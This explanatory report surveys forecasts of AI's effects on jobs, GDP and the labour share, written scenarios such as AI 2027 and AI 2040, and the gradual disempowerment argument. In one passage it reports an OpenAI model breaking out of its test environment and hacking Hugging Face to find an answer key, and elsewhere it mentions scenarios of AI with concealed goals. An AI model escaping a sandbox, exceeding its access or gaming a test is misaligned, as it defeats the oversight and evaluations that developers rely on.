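In the extreme scenario, the economy is about 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group get almost none of the increase. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so their total income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been, while the income of capital owners is 81 percent higher. In Anthropic's dollar figures, GDP in 2030 is about $44 trillion instead of $34 trillion. Workers receive roughly $20 trillion in both cases, while capital owners receive $24 trillion instead of $13 trillion.

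Pay also diverges between occupations. In cognitive occupations it is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, and in all others it is 34 percent higher because people who can do physical work have become scarce. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, similar in size to Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore what cognitive workers had lost and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. They also note that no government has ever transferred money on that scale in response to a new technology. When competition from Chinese imports hit American manufacturing regions, most of the people who lost out never received compensation.

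The US labour share was already falling. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, put it at 54.1 percent of output in early 2026, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives 53 percent for the second quarter. Both were record lows. The model starts from 60 percent, a conventional round figure, because the level depends on choices such as how to treat the income of the self-employed. The change in the share is more informative. If the two recent figures are comparable, the share fell by more in a few months than it does by 2030 in the modest scenario. That drop is worth watching, but it is weak evidence about AI, because quarterly figures are erratic and profits can rise for many other reasons.

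### What Americans' own assumptions imply

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how much people would use AI at work, how much time it saves, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long someone who lost a job to AI would need to find a new occupation.

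The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The other median answers were that people would use AI for 40 percent of what it could do, that it would cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, that roughly half of its use would be automation, and that a displaced worker would need eight months to find a new kind of job.

Respondents' views varied widely around these medians. While 39 percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suit it, but 49 percent thought it cut the time at least in half. The middle half of estimates for how much people would use AI ranged from 22 to 61 percent.

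The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The respondents did not predict these outcomes themselves, so someone whose answers lead to 4.6 percent unemployment in the model might well expect 20 percent if asked directly.

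The result also depends on how the researchers converted the eight tasks into a share of the economy, which is debatable. They treated six out of eight as 71 percent of all cognitive work. When they asked people in cognitive occupations how much of their own working time AI could take over by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. Using that figure instead would mean AI could take over about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario. People may underrate how exposed their own jobs are, but they know those jobs much better than they know contract law or laboratory science. The survey is better evidence of how much Americans disagree than of what the typical American expects.

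Anthropic's website lets visitors enter their own answers to the five questions, see the economy that follows from them and compare their answers with those of survey respondents. It introduces the model with the example of a nurse's working day. AI might record a patient's vital signs by itself and help the nurse draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It might also create a new task, such as checking how well an AI system has prioritised incoming patients.

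Trying different answers shows which disagreements change the results. For example, one visitor might think that AI will be able to do 60 percent of all work by 2030 but that people will use it for only a fifth of that. Another might think that it will be able to do 30 percent and that people will use it for two-fifths of that. Both expect AI to do 12 percent of the economy's work, so if their other answers match, they get the same GDP and the same unemployment rate. The site is useful for such comparisons, provided visitors remember that they are choosing settings within one model. Some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and visitors can't express that doubt through the five questions.

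### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for forecasts, since they can consider anything they think relevant, including forces that no model contains. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3 percent of the invited experts completed it.

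The participants first estimated how capable AI would be by 2030. Economists gave an average probability of 39 percent to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. They then forecast the economy both overall and on the assumption that progress was rapid. Overall, economists expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, about the same as now, in both 2030 and 2050. These are the median forecasts for 2050 if progress is rapid, with the AI employees and policy researchers combined:

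| | GDP growth per year | Adults working or looking for work | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent level | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI employees and policy researchers | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

Economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6 percent in this future. But with 55 percent of adults in the labour force and 6 percent of those unemployed, about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job, compared with 59 today. Employment in the imaginary town of 100 also fell as people stopped looking for work. Ageing explains part of the decline, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. Economists also expected the labour share to fall from 55.5 to 45 percent, the same level as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but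 twenty years later.

The two studies are much further apart on growth. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 3.3 percent a year for the five years to 2030, even with rapid AI progress. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent in the year to 2030. The main reason for the gap is that the studies treat adoption differently. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect. Karger and colleagues specified only what AI would be able to do, and many economists thought firms would be slow to use it, as they had been with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

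History supports the economists on the speed of adoption, although AI might help to redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. The forecasters also answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before that year's run of AI results in mathematics, so their odds of rapid progress may already be out of date. Their views on how rapid progress would affect the economy are less dated. Economists' forecasts for 2050 differed mainly because they disagreed about these effects, and less because they disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive. Taken together, their forecasts for the rapid case imply about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. Participation that low has no precedent in modern American statistics.

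### A three-day week or 40 percent unemployment

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a fall in the amount of work need not be a disaster. His blog post *AI, Unemployment and Work* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) compares an economy with 40 percent unemployment to one with a three-day week. If 100 people each work five days a week, their total falls from 500 days to 300 whether 40 of them lose their jobs or all of them move to a three-day week. Tabarrok concludes that the difference between catastrophe and wonderland "boils down to distribution".

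He also points out that something similar has happened before. Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, and unemployment did not rise to match. If we also count longer childhoods and retirements, work has fallen from about 30 percent of a person's life to about 10 percent.

The comparison helps counter the habit of treating less work as a loss in itself, but it leaves out pay. At an unchanged daily rate, everyone on a three-day week would earn 40 percent less, which most households would not welcome. To keep their incomes, they would need their daily rate to rise by two-thirds. The economy might be rich enough to afford that, but employers would have no obvious reason to offer it while AI was making their workers easier to replace.

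The arithmetic also treats workers as interchangeable. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, accountants and programmers lose work while employers are desperate for people in construction and repair. An accountant can't take over two days of an electrician's week, so sharing the remaining hours would require retraining a huge number of workers.

Shorter hours have also been slow to arrive. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Econlib puts the average week at about 47 hours in Keynes's day and 42 hours for full-time workers in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, found that executives were filling the time AI saves with more work. One said AI had cut an eight-hour job to two hours, and that he could now get 20 hours of work done. Tabarrok replies that governments have more control over how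 work is shared out than over what AI does to it, and suggests declaring an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays. This is feasible, and laws have helped shorten the working week before, but the outcome would depend on politics. The fall in hours since 1870 also took 150 years, whereas the model's scenarios cover less than four years.

### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues list what their model omits, and some of the omissions could reverse the results. In the model, lost wages don't reduce spending, an effect that the Triple Revolution committee's argument centred on in 1964. A central bank or a government can often counter an ordinary fall in demand, but if they failed, unemployment in the extreme scenario could be much higher than 11.9 percent. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, even though the boom in AI investment could end in one.

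The model also assumes that AI does not learn to do physical work, which is largely why the model stops at 2030. The 34 percent rise in pay outside cognitive occupations depends on this assumption. Karger and colleagues included capable robots in their rapid scenario, in which the economists they surveyed expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13 to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050, while the white-collar share held steady at about a fifth. Retraining as an electrician therefore looks like good advice in the model but not in the rapid scenario.

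The model understates how much displaced workers lose. Once they find a job in another field, they earn its full wage from the first day. Studies of real layoffs find that people who have to start again typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most. Cowen expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, but that would still leave, besides lost pay, the psychological, social and institutional strain of adjustment, which Fortune (2026) described as a possibly harder problem.

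The model's most important simplification may be its treatment of research. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so AI speeds up discovery only about as much as it enlarges the economy. By 2030 this adds less than 1 percent to productivity, even in the extreme scenario. The model leaves out the use of better AI to build better AI. The authors call the effect a lower bound, and more than one of their reviewers thought it too small. AI's work in mathematics in 2026 supports their objection, though it is still unclear how quickly theorems lead to products.

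The model also omits catastrophic risks, such as a war or the loss of control over AI systems, and political economy, meaning the contest over who makes the rules and who benefits from them. Written scenarios such as *AI 2027* try to cover both, but with much less numerical rigor.

### What GDP and the labour share can say about people's lives

GDP measures production, mostly at market prices, and misses much of what AI might do for people. If a chatbot gives someone free help with a tenancy dispute, GDP doesn't rise, and it may fall if that person would otherwise have paid a solicitor. The largest omission is the value of better health. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg that a cure for cancer would be worth $50 trillion, citing research by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. Most of that value would never appear in GDP, because Murphy and Topel estimated what longer, healthier lives are worth to the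 people living them.

A rise in GDP can also overstate how much better off people are. In an earlier essay, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek warned that computers and human labour might become cheaper while energy, food and housing became more expensive. A family whose pay kept up with average prices could still struggle with the rent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did not expect greater wealth to make Americans happier. They forecast a median household income of $100,000 in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast, but put average life satisfaction at 6.5 out of 10, below today's 6.7.

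Unlike GDP, the labour share shows whether growth is reaching people through their work. It doesn't show how labour income is divided among workers or who owns the capital. If a public fund owned much of a country's computing power and paid everyone an equal dividend, a labour share of 45 percent might do little harm. But if the extra $11 trillion of capital income in the extreme scenario went to American households in proportion to their current wealth, the richest tenth would receive nearly $8 trillion.

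The labour share is also a rough indicator of power. People whose work is valuable can strike or resign, and governments rely on taxing their pay, so a large fall would probably weaken their position. But the connection is loose, and neither figure measures the kinds of control people can lose while keeping their income. The housing officer who signs whatever the system recommends would count as a productivity gain in the model, because files close faster for the same salary. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario would also show the same growth and the same 4.6 percent unemployment for a country that had just abolished elections.

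## What can written scenarios of the future convey, and how can they mislead?

A written scenario describes one possible future in detail, and may or may not be meant as a forecast. Unlike an economic model, it can describe who abolished a country's elections and why nobody stopped them. It also puts events in order, so readers can follow how a change in office work leads to a decision about national security, whereas Korinek and colleagues' numerical scenarios give the state of the economy in 2030.

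### What a story can show

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. One of the scenario's five authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Much of the story for 2026 concerns a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster. This makes the model worth stealing. China's leaders are short of chips, so they start merging the country's AI research into one project. Their spies think they could steal a model from OpenBrain perhaps once before it tightened its security, so the leaders must choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they might not be able to steal.

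Late in the year, OpenBrain releases a version that costs a tenth as much. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal. Many workers fear they will be next, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. The Department of Defense quietly buys more from OpenBrain, although its procurement rules slow it down.

A table for December 2026 might list the lost jobs and OpenBrain's revenue. It wouldn't show that progress at one company led to both the programmers' troubles and the spies' plans, or that the protesters knew nothing about a choice in Beijing that could matter more to them than their jobs.

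### Four scenarios with different purposes

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast and aimed for "predictive accuracy". They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. In the story, AI takes some jobs and creates others in late 2026, and about a year later it surpasses people at every task. The story is bleak about control. It has two endings, which Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), sums up as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The group wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

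In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed this forecast with a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this story the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies have to publish their research methods, so competitors can catch up and outsiders can look for dangerous practices. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing it, for example with a remote kill switch, so neither gains much by abandoning it.

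Life still changes extremely fast. The countries pause in the mid-2030s at AI that beats top human experts (the group reserves "superintelligence" for systems well beyond that), and they cap economic growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, compared with 59 percent of adults today, and a "citizens' dividend" replaces their wages. Collective control is central to the plan, which is meant to keep the whole process reversible. But destroying data centres would restore only the balance between the two powers, not the jobs and skills people had in 2030, and it might cut off the income that funds the dividend.

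*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, presents five scenarios for policymakers, with Europe particularly in mind. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has two endings. To build the scenarios, the centre listed 25 factors, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest.

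The researchers left job losses out of the nine factors because they saw them as a consequence of how autonomously AI can act. Readers can learn more from the scenarios about who is in control. In the "Big AI" scenario, AI makes daily life easier while a few companies come to dominate the market. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth while human workers lose out. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

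British officials can test policies against the five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). A department could ask, for instance, how a retraining scheme would cope in each one. The office developed the original 2023 version with more than 70 experts. They took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, and cut these to 13 that made sense. The experts then voted to choose five. The June 2026 update treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and whether it replaces them are different questions.

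| Scenario | Work in 2030 | Control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles | People grant AI limited autonomy, and security measures contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | Considerable displacement | Many companies and countries have advanced AI, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Some losses, many new jobs | People stay involved in most tasks, and allies share safety standards |
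| Transformation Economy | A large share of office workers displaced | AI is mostly safe, but profits go abroad and Britain depends more on the US |
| Take-Off | Widespread displacement | AI systems with concealed goals have significant control of critical systems |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios assume AI of similar ability, so the difference in jobs comes from how firms and governments use it. Transformation Economy also distinguishes between control of AI systems, which people still have, and Britain's control of its own economy, which is weaker.

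The Government Office for Science attaches no likelihoods to its five scenarios, and all of them assume that the British government takes no new action. That assumption makes the scenarios useful for testing policies, but it also makes the bad ones worse than a realistic forecast would be, because a real government would presumably respond to mass job losses.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

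People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, although every added detail makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher odds, which cannot be right, because any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

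A scenario combines many steps of this kind. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance falls below half by the seventh step. A reader who finds each step convincing will probably find the whole story convincing too, even though at least one step will most likely not happen.

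Real events are rarely independent. For example, a company whose AI speeds up its research is also more likely to attract thieves. If the ten steps always happened together, the story would have a 90 percent chance of coming true. If some steps tended to prevent others, its chance could be far below 35 percent. But if each 90 percent is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the story's chance is 35 percent whether or not the steps are independent.

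An outcome can be likely even if one exact story leading to it is unlikely, because other routes may also lead to it. If half of the remaining 65 percent of cases reached the same ending, that ending would have about a two in three chance. People can also misuse the arithmetic to make almost any future look unlikely, by splitting it into 20 steps and setting the probability of each slightly too low.

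Readers remember dates better than other details, and the title *AI 2027* misled many of them. The AI Futures Project authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians, the years by which they put the chance at 50 percent, ranged from 2028 to 2035. If, for example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 percent chance, 2028 12 percent, 2029 10 percent, 2030 8 percent and 2031 7 percent, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total passes 50 percent only in 2031. The authors had explained this difference in a footnote, and in November 2025 they moved the explanation to the front.

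### Checking *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew they were describing only one of many possible futures. They compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go, and noted that the US military still finds it worthwhile to game out a conflict over Taiwan. They included so much detail mainly because people can later check and correct a concrete story, which they can't do with vague claims. They also found that writing out the whole sequence helped them notice connections they had missed. They offered prizes for rival scenarios.

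In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), checked the first year. They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. These are some of the individual results:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
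|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for that company | June | October |

Such grades depend on which prediction is used for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo also looked at the length of coding tasks that AI could complete reliably, and found progress slightly ahead of what their forecasting model implied. But the graph they had published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Compared with that curve, progress was only 66 percent as fast as predicted.

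The two were also grading their own work, so the independent *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists the evidence for and against each prediction, is a welcome check. Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

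The group's expectations have moved back and forth since publication. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that three of the forecasters behind the scenario moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An update in August changed little.

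METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would choose over the world's best human research team. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

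Progress can be behind the scenario by one measure and ahead by another, because the February grading covered test scores, revenue and computing power in 2025, while the November figure concerns how much AI speeds up research at one company. The November figure is also much less certain. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the conclusion. Their willingness to publish such a large miss supports the case for checkable predictions, but forecasts that move by a year or more within months give little reason for confidence in any particular date.

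The checks so far also cover only the parts that were easiest to predict. For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores, and its authors warned that their later predictions were much less certain. A correct guess about OpenAI's revenue is weak evidence about whether AI will deceive its developers or whether a few people will end up in control of it. Those parts of the scenario depend on how governments and machines behave in situations that have never occurred.

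### The dispute over *AI 2040*

Nobody can grade *AI 2040* in the same way, because events that differ from a recommendation don't refute it. The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts. At the group's request and without its review, the consultant published three remaining objections when the scenario launched. The main one was that the scenario is an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a forecast and a recommendation, so readers can't tell whether an event is included because the authors want it, because they think nothing better is politically possible, or just for realism.

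For example, *AI 2040* describes a world that goes through about five centuries of scientific progress in five years, during a supposed slowdown. The consultant doubted that even enthusiasts for rapid progress want that. If the story uses this pace because a slower one seemed politically impossible, it may make a slower pace look more extreme than it is. The ending, in which people hand control to AI, is ambiguous in the same way. The consultant wanted a far slower handover and advised removing every date after the US–China deal.

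The other objections concerned assumptions behind the plot. The consultant thought the story treats a race between the United States and China as the default, when fear of upheaval at home might make both governments cautious. It also assumes that AI's abilities will soon rise very sharply, although AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores. A reader of the group's announcement objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government takeover, which might happen in the United States if voters and politicians came to see AI companies as too powerful.

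Kokotajlo replied that he had some sympathy with the consultant's criticisms but denied assuming a sharp rise uncritically. He said that his published predictions had been wrong in both directions, and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that AI's use in speeding up AI research was a real-world effect, and probably the most important kind. On political realism, he told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that was "probably not going to listen". The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

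These odds show that the group doesn't claim its plan is likely, but they apply to the plan as a whole, so they don't answer the main objection. Readers still can't tell whether Kokotajlo and his colleagues would prefer a world in which 30 percent of people worked, or one in which the transition took 50 years. They could fix much of this by marking each major event as something they want, would accept or merely expect.

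### Futures in which institutions set the pace

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both assume that once AI becomes capable enough, society will change quickly unless governments hold AI back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They place views of AI on a two-axis chart, based on how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

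According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI executives take the technology's potential seriously but not the obstacles. The same is true, they think, of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI because they assume nothing else could contain it. People with the opposite outlook understand the obstacles well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and try to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI to keep improving fast and to change society a great deal, at a speed that depends mostly on how quickly people and organisations can change.

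Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast might expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic might reply that even if drugs were found quickly, clinical trials would still take years for reasons of safety and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the delay but should also ask whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps by running some tests in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators.

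Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a case where hospitals had good reason to adopt AI slowly. The health software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

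This view is partly compatible with the November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting the pace of research inside AI companies, where no regulator has to approve an experiment and staff are eager to use the tools. Research could speed up there while hospitals and courts changed slowly. But Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about how well AI can do research. They see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and in their own tests expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The two groups mainly disagree about whether AI that was far better than people at research could also remove the obstacles, for example by designing trials that satisfied regulators in weeks.

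Few of the written scenarios describe a future in which capable AI spreads slowly. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its five scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. It accepts that adoption of very capable AI could stay low, with fewer job losses as a result, if access were limited or legal and cultural barriers remained, but none of its scenarios describes this. Kapoor and colleagues haven't written such a scenario either, and until someone does, nobody can check their view against events as closely as they can check *AI 2027*.

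### Whether catastrophe crowds out other futures

Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026, and that this has happened about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. But one of the triggers in September was a real event that people had good reason to discuss. According to Rodriguez's interview, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Sinha's complaint, which covers utopian hype as well as panic, is more persuasive as a point about proportion. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes the related point that people have drawn up detailed roadmaps for building and aligning superintelligence but have barely discussed how to prepare society for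 it.

Scenario writers may favour harmful futures for reasons other than likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. Its researchers wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought the harmful ones more useful to policymakers, though they didn't think the omitted futures unlikely. This is sensible for contingency planning, but someone who reads the set as a representative sample of what might happen will be too pessimistic. The Government Office for Science seems to have noticed a similar bias in its 2023 set, since in 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities.

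The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that coordinated the 2023 letter, has also tried to encourage hopeful visions of the future. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* states that these are "in short supply" while warnings of dystopia are plentiful, and describes several projects meant to supply more. In 2022 the institute ran a worldbuilding contest, whose entrants wrote detailed roadmaps to a future they would like to live in. Its website *Tomorrow's AI*, from August 2025, has 13 interactive scenarios, both good and bad. The institute also lists a Foresight Institute project that includes a future built on "tool AI", meaning advanced systems that stay under human control and speed up progress without replacing people.

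Hopeful scenarios give readers something to aim for and to argue about, which a list of dangers can't do. Experiments are needed to find out whether they change anyone's mind. Like a story of extinction, a hopeful scenario with ten steps can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely. Writers may also be tempted to skip the parts that are hard to explain. For example, a writer who describes a world in which AI tools help everyone and replace no one needs to explain why employers who could save money by replacing people don't do it.

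Futures in which AI changes many things and people more or less cope get less attention than either extreme. The Slow Burn scenario is one of the few to describe such a future. In its version of 2030, displaced workers often take large pay cuts in new careers, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, and hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online. Most institutions still work much as before.

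Many of these calmer stories depend on AI running into technical limits, which now looks less likely. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce novel insights in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of November 2026. An ordinary 2030 is still possible, but probably only if people are slow to adopt very capable AI or choose to limit its use.

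## How could people lose control of their collective future without a sudden takeover?

A country could already be losing control of its direction while most of its institutions still work much as before. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without a coup or a rogue AI system, and without anyone intending it. People would give AI one role after another, each time because it was cheaper or better, until they were "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

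Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for a loss of influence that people have no realistic way to reverse. Heavy use of AI doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes has lost little if it can hire human planners again next year. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people might also keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling every AI system, much as airline passengers choose a destination and leave the flying to someone else.

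### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that governments and markets serve people fairly well at present, although nothing guarantees this. These institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Governments can't operate without taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

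The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI becomes able to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people, so institutions rely on people less.
2. Those in charge have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Voting and consumer choice also lose force, because part of their power is the threat that people will stop cooperating.
3. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI makes it easier to earn those rewards.
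4. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of influence in one leads to losses in the others.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the process, and in the worst case they can't even secure food and land.

Clickbait is a familiar example of harmful incentives. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that viewers often regret watching clickbait and its producers know it is poor. But producers who make something better lose their audience. Giving each producer a perfectly obedient AI system would mostly lead to more clickbait.

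The risk depends heavily on whether people stop being needed. Economists point out that even if machines are better at everything, there should be some wage at which hiring a person is profitable. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh what they add. Few firms would want to employ a 12-year-old even for a dollar an hour, and he expects firms with very capable AI to see adults in much the same way. This may be a long way off. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which would leave many people with valuable work for some time.

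### The economy, culture and the state

Coffee is one of the paper's examples of how an economy serves people. Because people want coffee and can pay for it, strangers grow, ship and roast it, whether or not they care about the drinkers. People have this influence over the economy because they have money to spend, and most people get their money from work.

People could lose this influence without becoming poorer. Suppose households buy 70 of every 100 units that an economy produces. Output then grows tenfold, but all the growth is in chips, power stations and robots that companies sell to one another. Households still buy 70 units, so they live as well as before, but their share of the total has fallen to 7 percent. They could then lose access to goods they now buy. For example, someone who wants coffee farmland for a data centre could outbid the growers.

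Until recently, people were the only makers of culture, including stories, jokes and beliefs, and its only audience. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence. AI can now spread ideas with much less human involvement. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Reports of the conversation ended up in the text used to train later models, and some of those models produced hostile remarks about him, though nobody had planned this.

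If AI did all the productive work, a society could adopt beliefs that were terrible for its members and still grow richer and stronger. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* but calls this "a great point".

A state depends on people's cooperation, most clearly in its army. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade thousands of soldiers to join. If someone announces on the radio that they are the new president, Duvenaud says, people can phone soldiers they know to check. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. With an army of robots, whoever has administrator access would not need anyone else's consent. A country could buy such an army for good reasons, such as to keep its young people out of combat, and lose one of its main protections against tyranny without anyone breaking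 a law.

### How one loss speeds up another

Suppose AI replaces a country's lorry drivers, who could once have emptied the supermarkets within a week by going on strike. Their union loses its members' fees and closes the legal team that used to challenge surveillance at work. The haulage companies spend some of their extra profit on lobbying and advertising, much of it about how dangerous human drivers were. The finance ministry collects less tax from drivers' pay and more from the companies' profits, so it listens to the companies more. When ministers propose automating the border police, the union that would have led the opposition no longer exists.

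Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing one loss can move the problem elsewhere. If the state replaces the drivers' lost wages, they have as much money as before but depend on the state for it, just when the state needs them less.

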